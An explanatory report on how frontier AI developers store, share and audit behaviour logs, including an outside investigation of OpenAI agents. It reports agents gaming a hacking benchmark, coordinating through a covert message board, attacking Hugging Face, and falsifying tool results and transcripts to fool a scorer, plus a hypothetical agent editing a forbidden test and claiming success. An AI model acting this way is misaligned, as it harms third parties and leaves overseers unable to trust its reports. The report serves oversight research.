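# Sharing and auditing behaviour logs across frontier AI developers

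## What is a behaviour log, and who holds one?

A behaviour log is the stored record of what an AI system received, produced and did, along with details of the circumstances, such as the model version and the safeguards in force. Companies that run large AI models routinely accumulate these logs and use them to catch abuse, trace faults and, where customers allow it, train later models. Outsiders rarely see the logs, and nobody can yet compare different companies' logs to work out whose systems misbehave more often. Researchers and policy groups have proposed ways of sharing and auditing the logs of the "frontier" developers, the handful of companies with the most capable models, to make such comparisons possible.

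Developers, deployers and independent evaluators have different interests in behaviour logs. A developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, builds the model. A deployer provides the model to its own staff or customers, as a bank does when it gives its programmers a coding assistant. An independent evaluator is an outside body that examines a developer's systems or records and reports its own conclusions. Examples are METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. One company can fill two of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops the Claude models and also deploys them in its own chat app.

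For a simple chatbot, the log is little more than questions and answers. An agent, meaning a system that works through a task by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, can leave a record thousands of steps long. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this record shows behaviour that a final score does not. They examined runs of τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but on 13 tasks where the simulated customer pressed for a forbidden refund or upgrade, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The team found this by using a judge model, a language model that reads transcripts and labels the behaviour in them. The benchmark runs covered a small number of tasks, and real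 customers may push more or less than simulated ones.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a software company gives its programmers a coding agent built on a commercial model. The company reaches the model through the model developer's API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. A programmer types, "The invoice test fails in December. Fix the bug, and leave the tests alone." An attempt at a task like this, from first input to last output, is called a run. The part of the log that records the run in order is its transcript.

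Kirgis and colleagues divide the log of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. Here they include the programmer's request and the scaffold's instructions, tool list and stopping rules. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory. The developer may add its own system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the programmer never sees. The task comes from the benchmark in the runs that Kirgis and colleagues studied, but from the programmer and the company in ordinary use.

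Execution is a loop between the model and the scaffold. The model first writes a chain of thought, text addressed to itself, reasoning that the test probably fails because the code counts months from zero. It then writes a tool call, a request to run the test. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold carries out the request on some machine, collects the result ("1 failed") and sends it back to the model with everything that came before. On the next pass, the model writes that changing the date the test expects would also make the test pass, and it writes a tool call to edit the test file. The scaffold makes the edit, and the test passes.

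The outputs are the changed files, the reply to the programmer ("I fixed the bug and all tests pass") and the reason the loop ended, which can be the model's own judgement, a step limit, a timeout or a spending cap. A benchmark run also produces a grade. Kirgis and colleagues also want the grader's input, rubric and decision in the log, because graders make mistakes too.

| What the log holds | In the example | Part of the run | What produces it |
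|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Leave the tests alone"; list of tools; system prompt | Inputs | User, scaffold and developer |
| Chain of thought | Changing the expected date would also work | Execution | Model |
| Tool call | Edit the test file | Execution | Model writes it, scaffold carries it out |
| Tool result | "1 passed" | Execution | Machine on which the tool runs |
| Reply | "I fixed the bug" | Outputs | Model |
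| Monitor flag | "Edited a protected file" | Added during or after the run | Classifier run by developer or deployer |

The monitor flag in the last row doesn't fit the three-part division because it is a judgement about the run rather than part of it. It still belongs in the log, and OpenAI says the logs it keeps on API customers include classifier outputs.

Each row changes how the others should be read. The run looks like a success from the reply alone. The tool call shows the edit to the test, but editing a test is a normal request from a programmer, and only the instruction makes it a violation. Kirgis and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reward hacking, their term for an agent satisfying the scoring without doing the task. They conclude that an analyst needs the full set of instructions and constraints, as well as the actions, to identify it.

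A log also needs data about the run. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027), a proposal for a database for agent records, lists the model, the tools and their versions, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It also lists delays, retries, error codes and token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

Zheng and Yang also explain why a developer's servers do not hold a record as tidy as the table above. The servers receive separate requests, each carrying the conversation so far. Unless the scaffold attaches a session identifier, somebody has to work out which requests belong together from the text they share. In a month of traffic from their own production system, consecutive requests from the same piece of work sometimes came hours or days apart. Agents also start sub-agents, so one run branches into several.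 Long-running agents also "compact" their context, replacing earlier messages with a summary to save space. In the example, compaction could drop the words "leave the tests alone". A reader who had only the later requests would then see the agent edit a test without seeing that it had been told not to.

### Where the pieces end up

In the example, nobody holds the full run. Anthropic's *API and data retention* classes its tools for running commands and editing text as client-side, meaning they run on the customer's machines. When Claude controls a whole desktop, the screenshots and files also stay with the customer. The developer receives whatever the scaffold sends back with the next request. If a command changes forty files and prints one line, the developer has the command and that line. The software company can inspect the forty files, but it lacks the developer's classifier scores and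 often the chain of thought, which many developers hide or show only in summary.

Tool providers and users may hold other parts of the log. When an agent calls a third-party tool server, OpenAI leaves the data sent there to that server's own retention policy. The programmer's laptop may also hold a fairly full copy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores session transcripts there in plain text for 30 days by default. According to Anthropic, these transcripts contain anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text.

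An auditor who asks a developer for behaviour logs will get very different records depending on how customers reach the model. Most cases fall into five settings, which the published terms of Anthropic and OpenAI illustrate.

**Consumer chat.** When a person talks to Claude in Anthropic's app, Anthropic is both developer and deployer, and it holds nearly the whole record of an ordinary conversation. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, users can delete a chat, and the company then removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. If the user lets Anthropic train on the chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as a breach of the usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Once the text is deleted, an auditor could still count the flagged chats but could no longer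 check whether they were flagged correctly.

By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to monitor for abuse. It keeps these logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Some features store more data, and OpenAI keeps conversations saved through the API until the customer deletes them.

As of June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* stated that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, except for flagged material and services whose storage the customer controls. But its developer documentation of September 2026 states that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. The policy may have changed over the summer, or the two documents may use "retain" differently. An auditor relying only on the published terms could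 not be sure that last month's ordinary API transcripts exist.

A developer that also runs the agent can have a more complete log, covering what the model did and much of what its tools did. For example, Anthropic sells a hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, that keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them. Anthropic also keeps data from its hosted code-execution tool for up to 30 days.

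Developers keep some business customers' text only briefly or not at all. Many companies have confidentiality duties that rule out leaving text with a supplier, and they can apply for zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither prompts nor responses once it has answered the request. Even then, Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material.

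Anthropic then narrowed the option for its strongest models. From June 2026 it required 30 days of retention for its "Covered Models", at first Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its stated reason, in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, and each looks unremarkable by itself. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* also listed Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

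Customers in regulated industries struggled with the requirement, and both developers have since moved towards the same compromise, in which the customer holds the log. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) describes a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of that data and sends any flags to the customer, whose own staff review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the underlying text. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, for particular models, when it needs to investigate or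 prevent severe risks.

If these systems spread, the transcripts that matter most to an auditor, those of the strongest models doing serious work inside banks and hospitals, will be scattered across individual customers' storage accounts. Neither developer could hand them over on request, but they won't necessarily be deleted quickly. For some business accounts, Anthropic keeps transcripts of local agent sessions for six years by default, under a compliance service meant for the customer's own oversight.

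**Models resold through cloud providers.** A company can also rent Claude through Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 customers on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. Data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. According to AWS's *Data retention*, as it stood in October 2026, Bedrock no longer shares any content with model developers. AWS itself keeps Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review it, but it keeps nothing for Claude Opus 4.8.

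Which company holds a model's logs depends on where the customer buys access. Anthropic does not receive transcripts from its models on Amazon Bedrock, where retained data stays with AWS, and it describes Google Cloud's equivalent service in the same way. But if the customer buys the same model through Microsoft's Foundry, or through a separate AWS product called Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the data processor.

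**Internal use and testing.** Developers use their models internally and test them before and after release. The developer can write the task, run the scaffold, own the machines and read the hidden chain of thought. In a test, it also controls what Kirgis and colleagues call the evaluation harness, the infrastructure that hosts the agent's working environment, tracks its calls to the model and handles the grading. The resulting logs are probably the most complete anywhere. The public terms are least informative about these logs, because they concern customers' data and set no retention period for a company's own experiments. Apart from any legal duty, the developer decides whether to keep a transcript of a worrying test until somebody asks for it. The fullest outside access to logs so far, at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, covered records of this kind but not customer traffic.

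An evaluator that runs its own tests over the API holds a partial log. It controls the harness and can save every tool result, but it sees only as much of the chain of thought as the developer releases, and it may not know what the developer's system prompt contained.

### What outsiders already get

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, has tried to establish what developers should disclose after releasing a model and how much they actually disclose. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, written for the Partnership, Pratt and Tanjaya set out four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research into effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. Under the first, they ask for tools that would let trusted third parties analyse activity logs. They found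 that developers collect some of this information but generally do not share it, either in aggregate or in detail. Their review draws on material from around the beginning of 2025, so it does not reflect later disclosures.

Pratt and Tanjaya partly explain this by the scattering described above. The companies that build applications generate the data, but privacy rules and competition may prevent them from passing it on, and the developer may never receive it. Nobody has settled who is responsible, which leads to what Pratt and Tanjaya call "finger-pointing". They suggest that deployers are better placed to collect usage information and developers to aggregate and publish it. That seems sensible for statistics but less obviously workable for transcripts, since a bank that refuses to leave its text with Anthropic is unlikely to send it back for publication.

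Some material does reach the public, most regularly as aggregate usage reports. Pratt and Tanjaya single out Anthropic's Economic Index and Clio, a tool that summarises conversations in groups so that analysts need not read individual ones, as an early example to build on. Such reports show what people ask for, such as the share of conversations about programming or homework. They do not show how often Claude edits a test after a programmer has forbidden it, because a topic count puts those runs in the same category as runs where Claude obeyed.

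System cards, the long documents that developers publish alongside a new model, come closer to showing behaviour. They describe the developer's tests and often include excerpts from transcripts. Research papers include such excerpts too. Kirgis and colleagues reproduce one from a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o3 model, facing a test of its scientific knowledge, wrote that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". An excerpt shows that something happened once, but readers can't tell whether the behaviour is rare or common because they don't know how many runs the developer searched to find the excerpt.

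There are also public collections of conversations, the best known of which is WildChat, a set of ChatGPT exchanges gathered by outside researchers. Anyone can read the full conversations and count whatever they like, but the conversations come only from users who agreed to share them. Such chats also contain no hidden reasoning, monitor flags or commands run on a server, so they cannot show what an agent does when it can delete files.

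For agents, the closest available logs come from benchmarks. SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, two widely used tests of coding agents, have begun to release logs with tool calls and results alongside scores. But the tasks are artificial, and the people who submit the runs choose the scaffold and settings with the score in mind. Readers can't tell from these logs whether the same model takes the same shortcuts when working for a paying customer.

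Developers that offer their models only through an API routinely monitor for abuse, so they already count violations in some form. Publishing these records would also help a good deal, but Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone publishes even summaries of the findings.

### Why one developer's logs are not enough

Suppose a developer gave an evaluator access to all its logs, and the evaluator found the developer's coding agent editing tests it was forbidden to change in one run out of 500. The cause might be the model itself, a popular scaffold that several developers' models share, the way programmers phrase their requests, or something in the public code that the whole industry trains on. These explanations are hard to tell apart with a single company's logs.

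Benchmark runs, in which anyone can test several developers' models on the same tasks, suggest how much comparison can add. Kirgis and colleagues had transcripts from 13 models on the airline test. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since these patterns suggest a problem with the task rather than the agent. Checking by hand, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some answer keys contradicted the airline's written policy. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0% on the test's strictest measure, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds five times out of five. An evaluator with transcripts from only one model might still have caught the errors by close reading, but would have had much less reason to suspect them and could easily have reported that the model was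 weak when the test was at fault.

The same confusion could arise with real customers, where it would do more harm. If the forbidden edits come from one company's training, that company can fix them, and its customers can use another supplier in the meantime. If every developer's agents make these edits at about the same rate, switching supplier doesn't help, and a regulator who punishes the only company that shared its logs is punishing it for its openness.

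## What happened when outsiders read one developer's logs?

OpenAI has come closest to being that company. In July and August 2026 it let three outside researchers read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of its agents, including their raw chains of thought. The transcripts came from internal test runs and contained no customer traffic. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their report, describes what the agents did and how far the logs could support each finding.

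The runs were part of a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone. An estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the specified way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in a software repository they all used to install packages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

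### Two records of the same week

OpenAI supplied two records of these events. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments, because agents had to split a file across hundreds or thousands of entries to share it. After piecing the fragments together, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files. The board was part of a folder with about 20 million entries, and the agents marked their messages by starting them with "zz". The investigators received only the "zz" entries, but they reviewed a sample of the rest with an OpenAI researcher and saw no sign of deliberate messages there.

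The other record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. One million tokens is more text than *War and Peace*.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI's staff prepared the datasets they asked for, and nine of the company's researchers answered questions about the process. Those questions took up much of the investigation because the first sets of transcripts turned out to cover less than half of the attack.

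### Three visits

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI selected them | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Signs of the intrusion | Little with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | As before | How agents reasoned and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
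| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including 1,196 from a new search | Contact with the message board | The order of events, the agents' joint projects and their falsified tool results |

On the first visit, the outsiders started with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the board. They asked for more, and OpenAI produced about 200 further transcripts and the full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. After the visit, they sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set, but also offered to publish on the data they had if they could state its limits. OpenAI chose to have them publish on the existing data, telling them that collecting everything they had asked for would take substantial extra time.

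During the second visit, the outside readers learned how OpenAI had picked the 285 runs. Its staff had searched for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as Hugging Face's web domain, the vulnerabilities the agents used, or the board's address. This is a sensible way for a security team to retrace a break-in, but a poor basis for describing what the agents typically did, because the search selects runs for containing the behaviour in question.

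To measure how much they were missing, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could match only three of the 15 to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and matched six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them to the 285 transcripts and estimated that the true share was roughly 30%. It then assembled the larger set.

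The new selection rule was simple enough for an outsider to check. It took in every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July, by either of the two models involved, whose transcript contained the board's address. This produced 1,074 transcripts from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale. (The earlier list of indicators had included the same address, so it is unclear why that search caught so few.)

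The wider set of transcripts changed the findings considerably. The investigators had seen the word "PHASEONE" all over the board and taken it for a stage in some joint project. With more transcripts, they realised it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. During its active periods, it accounted for about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The investigators could also now see who had written and who had read many of the messages, which let them sort the messages into projects and put the projects in order. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. This was partly because they asked a better question, as their earlier search for deception in the 285 transcripts had missed the falsified results.

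The new set also let them calculate how often agents on the board joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. The same calculation on the 285 runs would have meant very little, because OpenAI had chosen those runs for signs of the attack. The 90% figure still covers only agents that had found the board. Wijk and colleagues give the number of agents launched only as tens of thousands, so readers can't work out how often an agent with an impossible task finds such a board and joins a group of cheats.

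### How much was still missing?

The investigators could check the two records against each other. If the transcripts were complete, the tool call that posted each message on the board should appear in one of the transcripts.

The outsiders set the file fragments aside and drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July. For each message, an AI agent searched all the transcripts for the call that had written it, and tried other methods if that failed. It found the exact call for 93 messages. For six more, it identified an agent that had probably written the message but could not find the exact call. The report's itemised list has seven such cases, so one of the two counts is wrong. The agent found no author for the remaining message.

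The near misses show where transcripts lose material. Three of the messages appeared on the board after their author's transcript had ended, one of them about three and a half hours later, which suggests that OpenAI's copies had lost the ends of some runs. Two more fell into gaps left by "container resets", which return an agent's machine and memory to an earlier state. The transcript loses everything between that state and the reset, but the board keeps any messages the agent posted in that time. Both messages came from the same agent, which wrote in its chain of thought about finding messages that it did not remember sending.

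From the test, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but they estimate that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of the activity. An auditor who heard only the first figure might not realise that most of the transcripts have small gaps.

A sample of 100 also leaves room for error. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 86% to 97% for 93 hits, and about 95% upwards for 99 hits. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the loss from resets at 3 to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the first test.

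The method can detect gaps only where the activity left a mark on the board. Agents also passed files to each other through an outside service and through Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the repository, and the investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. The board might also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since agents had gained administrator rights over the machines it ran on by 19 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed, so they consider serious alteration unlikely.

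The investigation officially covered events from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to the repository. Agents were already leaving each other messages there at that time, but OpenAI erased the messages when it replaced the repository on 6 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

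### Putting the times back

The transcripts listed each agent's actions in order but gave only approximate times for the start and end of the whole run. With over a thousand agents copying one another, the investigators needed to know when each action happened. OpenAI told them it could not recover this information with the time and computing power available.

So they looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They spaced the agent's steps evenly in time between two such moments. If an agent saw 14:00 at its 100th step and 15:00 at its 200th, they dated its 150th step to 14:30.

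They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because clock sightings come in clusters and most trials fell inside them. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The clock sightings were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

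That is accurate enough for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but less reliable for deciding which agent did something first. Three agents seem to have falsified tool results before the agent whose method spread on the board, but the investigators say the timestamps may be wrong. One apparent case is dated before the board existed, which they think is an error.

### Falsified tool results

In at least 96 of these transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified some of the tool results. These ought to be the most dependable part of a transcript, because they come from the machine rather than the model.

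They did it for the score. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. Instead, they put a great deal of work into making their records look legitimate and shared the results on the board.

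Every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious test. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" has "SPOOFTEST" as its recorded result. They found no agent that had used the method to fake a success. Many agents tried to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, but the investigators found none that had succeeded. Some agents edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the real transcripts, which OpenAI recorded elsewhere.

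The true share is probably higher than 7%, because the judge model missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. More worryingly, a skilful falsification would leave no trace for a judge model to find. Wijk and colleagues answer that perfect concealment is far harder than the crude tests, and that if agents had progressed from one to the other, some half-successful attempts should have turned up. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on AI readers that had overlooked some of the crude tests, and the investigators do not rule out subtler cases.

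At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or closer to half by looser criteria. The investigators found no agent trying to alter its chain of thought. This helped them, because agents often wrote openly there about what they were testing and celebrated when it worked. Without that text, a wrong result in a transcript could easily be mistaken for a software fault.

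### AI readers

The three investigators could not have read even a hundredth of this material in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. In each "sweep", the model went through every transcript in pieces, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans. It listed relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read these write-ups and checked some of the passages themselves.

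They ran 12 sweeps on the full set, which was possible because OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in free API credits over the three visits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

Several of the report's main figures come from these sweeps, including the count of roughly 700 agents that joined the attack. The sweep for tampering missed real cases, and the sweep for agents that thought of alerting a human returned ten, of which only three to six were genuine. None of those agents alerted anyone. AI agents also made mistakes later in the process. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

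The AI readers also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics". The AI reader that wrote this up did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to look again, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board, which consisted of the other attackers.

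A more basic difficulty was that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and those agents had cooperated with one another on work they knew was off limits. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have. One of them wrote, in a post archived by the newsletter The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect the AI readers to sabotage the work, and that understanding such incidents looks likely to get harder.

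Even if the AI agents were honest and accurate, the investigators would still have had too much to read. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and on the last visit the investigators did not have time to take in much of the output from three of the 12 sweeps.

The AI readers were slow to notice some things and too forgiving about others, but they found the falsified results and traced 93 of 100 messages. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treats the episode as a real-world test of whether people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and it goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the idea fell short. Wijk and colleagues think that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. A fairer test would be to have people, or a model from another company,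 read a random sample of the same transcripts and see how often they disagree with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who set the terms?

OpenAI describes the work as an independent investigation, but some readers of the report objected to the word "independent". OpenAI set the dates, supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information from the text. It also decided whether the investigators could come back.

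The investigation's dates excluded some of the agents' related behaviour. They had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigation was also limited to seven agreed questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation did not cover three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

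The last of these omissions matters most for preventing a repeat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted outsiders to be able to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry like this could take weeks or months.

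The investigators also had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This made it hard to test explanations of the agents' behaviour. The report suggests, for example, that impossible tasks pushed agents into cheating, and that they tampered because they believed a scorer would read the transcripts. Both explanations fit what the agents wrote, but the transcripts alone can't settle whether they are right. The obvious test would be to run the same model again with a solvable task, or with a note that nobody will read the transcript, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

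In their defence, the investigators point out that OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions freely and shared more data several times when asked. They took no payment apart from the API credits. METR had argued beforehand that a narrow first inquiry is worth having because it gets basic facts out quickly. Platformer emphasised that OpenAI didn't have to do any of this, given how lightly the United States regulates AI companies.

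The public also learned things from the outsiders that it would not have learned from OpenAI. The company published its own account on the same day, which ran to 37 pages against the investigators' 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company's version for including almost no verbatim model reasoning. The two reports do not confirm each other, because the investigators did not see OpenAI's before publication and checking its claims was outside their scope.

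The critics' strongest evidence is a footnote in which the investigators write that they were conscious of the risk that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to see its logs again has a reason to go easy on the company, and readers can't tell how much difference that made here.

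The investigators also cannot tell whether OpenAI's agents are unusual, because they had no other developer's logs on which to run the same search. OpenAI's researchers told them that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May, and similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

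## What common format would logs need?

An investigator would need one program that could read both developers' logs to run the same search on each. Developers built their logging for their own engineers, so the records would have different layouts and different names for the same things.

Companies can agree on the file type, the field names or what the fields mean. If two companies agree on a file type, one company's software can open the other's logs. If they also agree on field names, a program can find the `error` field in both. It still can't compare error rates unless both companies count the same events as errors.

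*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and found that researchers have made much more progress on standardising the structure of logs than the meaning of their entries. Converters can put records from different systems into the same layout, but two entries of the same type may still describe different things.

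### When is a tool call an error?

Two research groups define "error" precisely but differently. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents built on five frameworks, using 31,779 public transcripts of benchmark runs. Its converter looks for an exit code, the number a command returns when it ends, and counts any value other than zero as an error.

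*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging package for agents written in Python. The package records an error when the function that runs a tool raises an exception, meaning the function stops abnormally instead of returning a result.

Suppose an agent does the four things in the table below, and its tool returns the output of a failed command as ordinary text.

| Event | Exit-code rule | Exception rule |
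|---|---|---|
| A text search finds nothing (exit code 1) | Error | No error |
| A test fails (exit code 1) | Error | No error |
| A test fails, but the agent pipes the output through a second command to shorten it (exit code 0) | No error | No error |
| The tool crashes before it returns anything | No exit code, so probably no error | Error |

The exit-code rule finds two errors, and the exception rule finds a different one. Both miss the shortened test run because the shell by default reports only the exit code of the last command in the chain.

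Either rule is reasonable for its purpose. But an agent that keeps testing its work, as a careful programmer would, will have errors counted against it under the exit-code rule and none under the exception rule. If one developer's logs used the exit-code rule and another's used the exception rule, a careful agent from the first developer could look less reliable than a careless one from the second.

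Refusals are harder still, because they take several forms. The model may write "I can't help with that", or do half the task and stop, or a separate safety filter may block the request before the model can respond. Many logs contain a "finish reason", which records why the model stopped writing. When a model politely declines, the finish reason is often "stop", just as it would be if the model had obeyed, because the reply ended normally. An analyst who counted refusals from this field alone could catch the filter's blocks and miss most of the model's own refusals.

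### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a common format for recording what happens when one piece of software calls another. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation, such as a request to a model, with its start and end times. A span can have another span as its parent, and all the spans from one piece of work form a tree called a trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* adds names for what language models and agents do. The trace for the agent with the failing invoice test would begin with a span for the whole agent, with a span below it for each model request ("chat") and each tool call ("execute_tool"). With timed spans, the investigators at OpenAI would have avoided most of their guesswork about when each action happened.

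The project sets out the fields for single requests in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and those for agents in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The main ones are:

| What the field holds | Name | When to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Always |
| Provider | `gen_ai.provider.name` | Always |
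| Model the customer asked for | `gen_ai.request.model` | If available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Agent's name and version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | If available |
| Conversation identifier | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | If available |
| Tokens read and written | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Type of error | `error.type` | If the operation ended in an error |
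| Messages and system prompt | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`, `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Only if the user turns them on |
| Descriptions of the available tools | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Only if the user turns them on |

These fields help an engineer find out why a system is slow, expensive or broken. They are less useful for judging behaviour, because a log can follow the conventions in full without containing any message text. OpenTelemetry warns that message text is likely to contain personal data, and it allows logging software to filter or shorten the text even when the user has chosen to record it. Without the text, the log of the invoice run would show the order of the model and tool calls and the number of tokens, but not the programmer's instruction to leave the tests alone.

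Some of the names are also misleading. For example, `gen_ai.provider.name` doesn't always identify the model's developer. If a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the correct value is `aws.bedrock`, so an analyst who sorted the logs by this field to compare developers would count Anthropic's model as Amazon's. Many companies also offer their models through APIs that imitate OpenAI's, and logging software may then record the provider as `openai`. OpenTelemetry acknowledges the problem and suggests using the model names and the server address to identify the actual system.

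The two model fields need similar care. A customer may ask for `gpt-4` and get an answer from `gpt-4-0613`, a specific version. Only the second name identifies the model whose behaviour the log records, but the conventions recommend including it without requiring it.

OpenTelemetry's conventions fix the name of the "error" field but leave much of its meaning open. The value can be a provider's code, an exception name or another short label. OpenTelemetry asks makers of logging software to document which errors they report, which would at least let an analyst discover that two systems report different ones.

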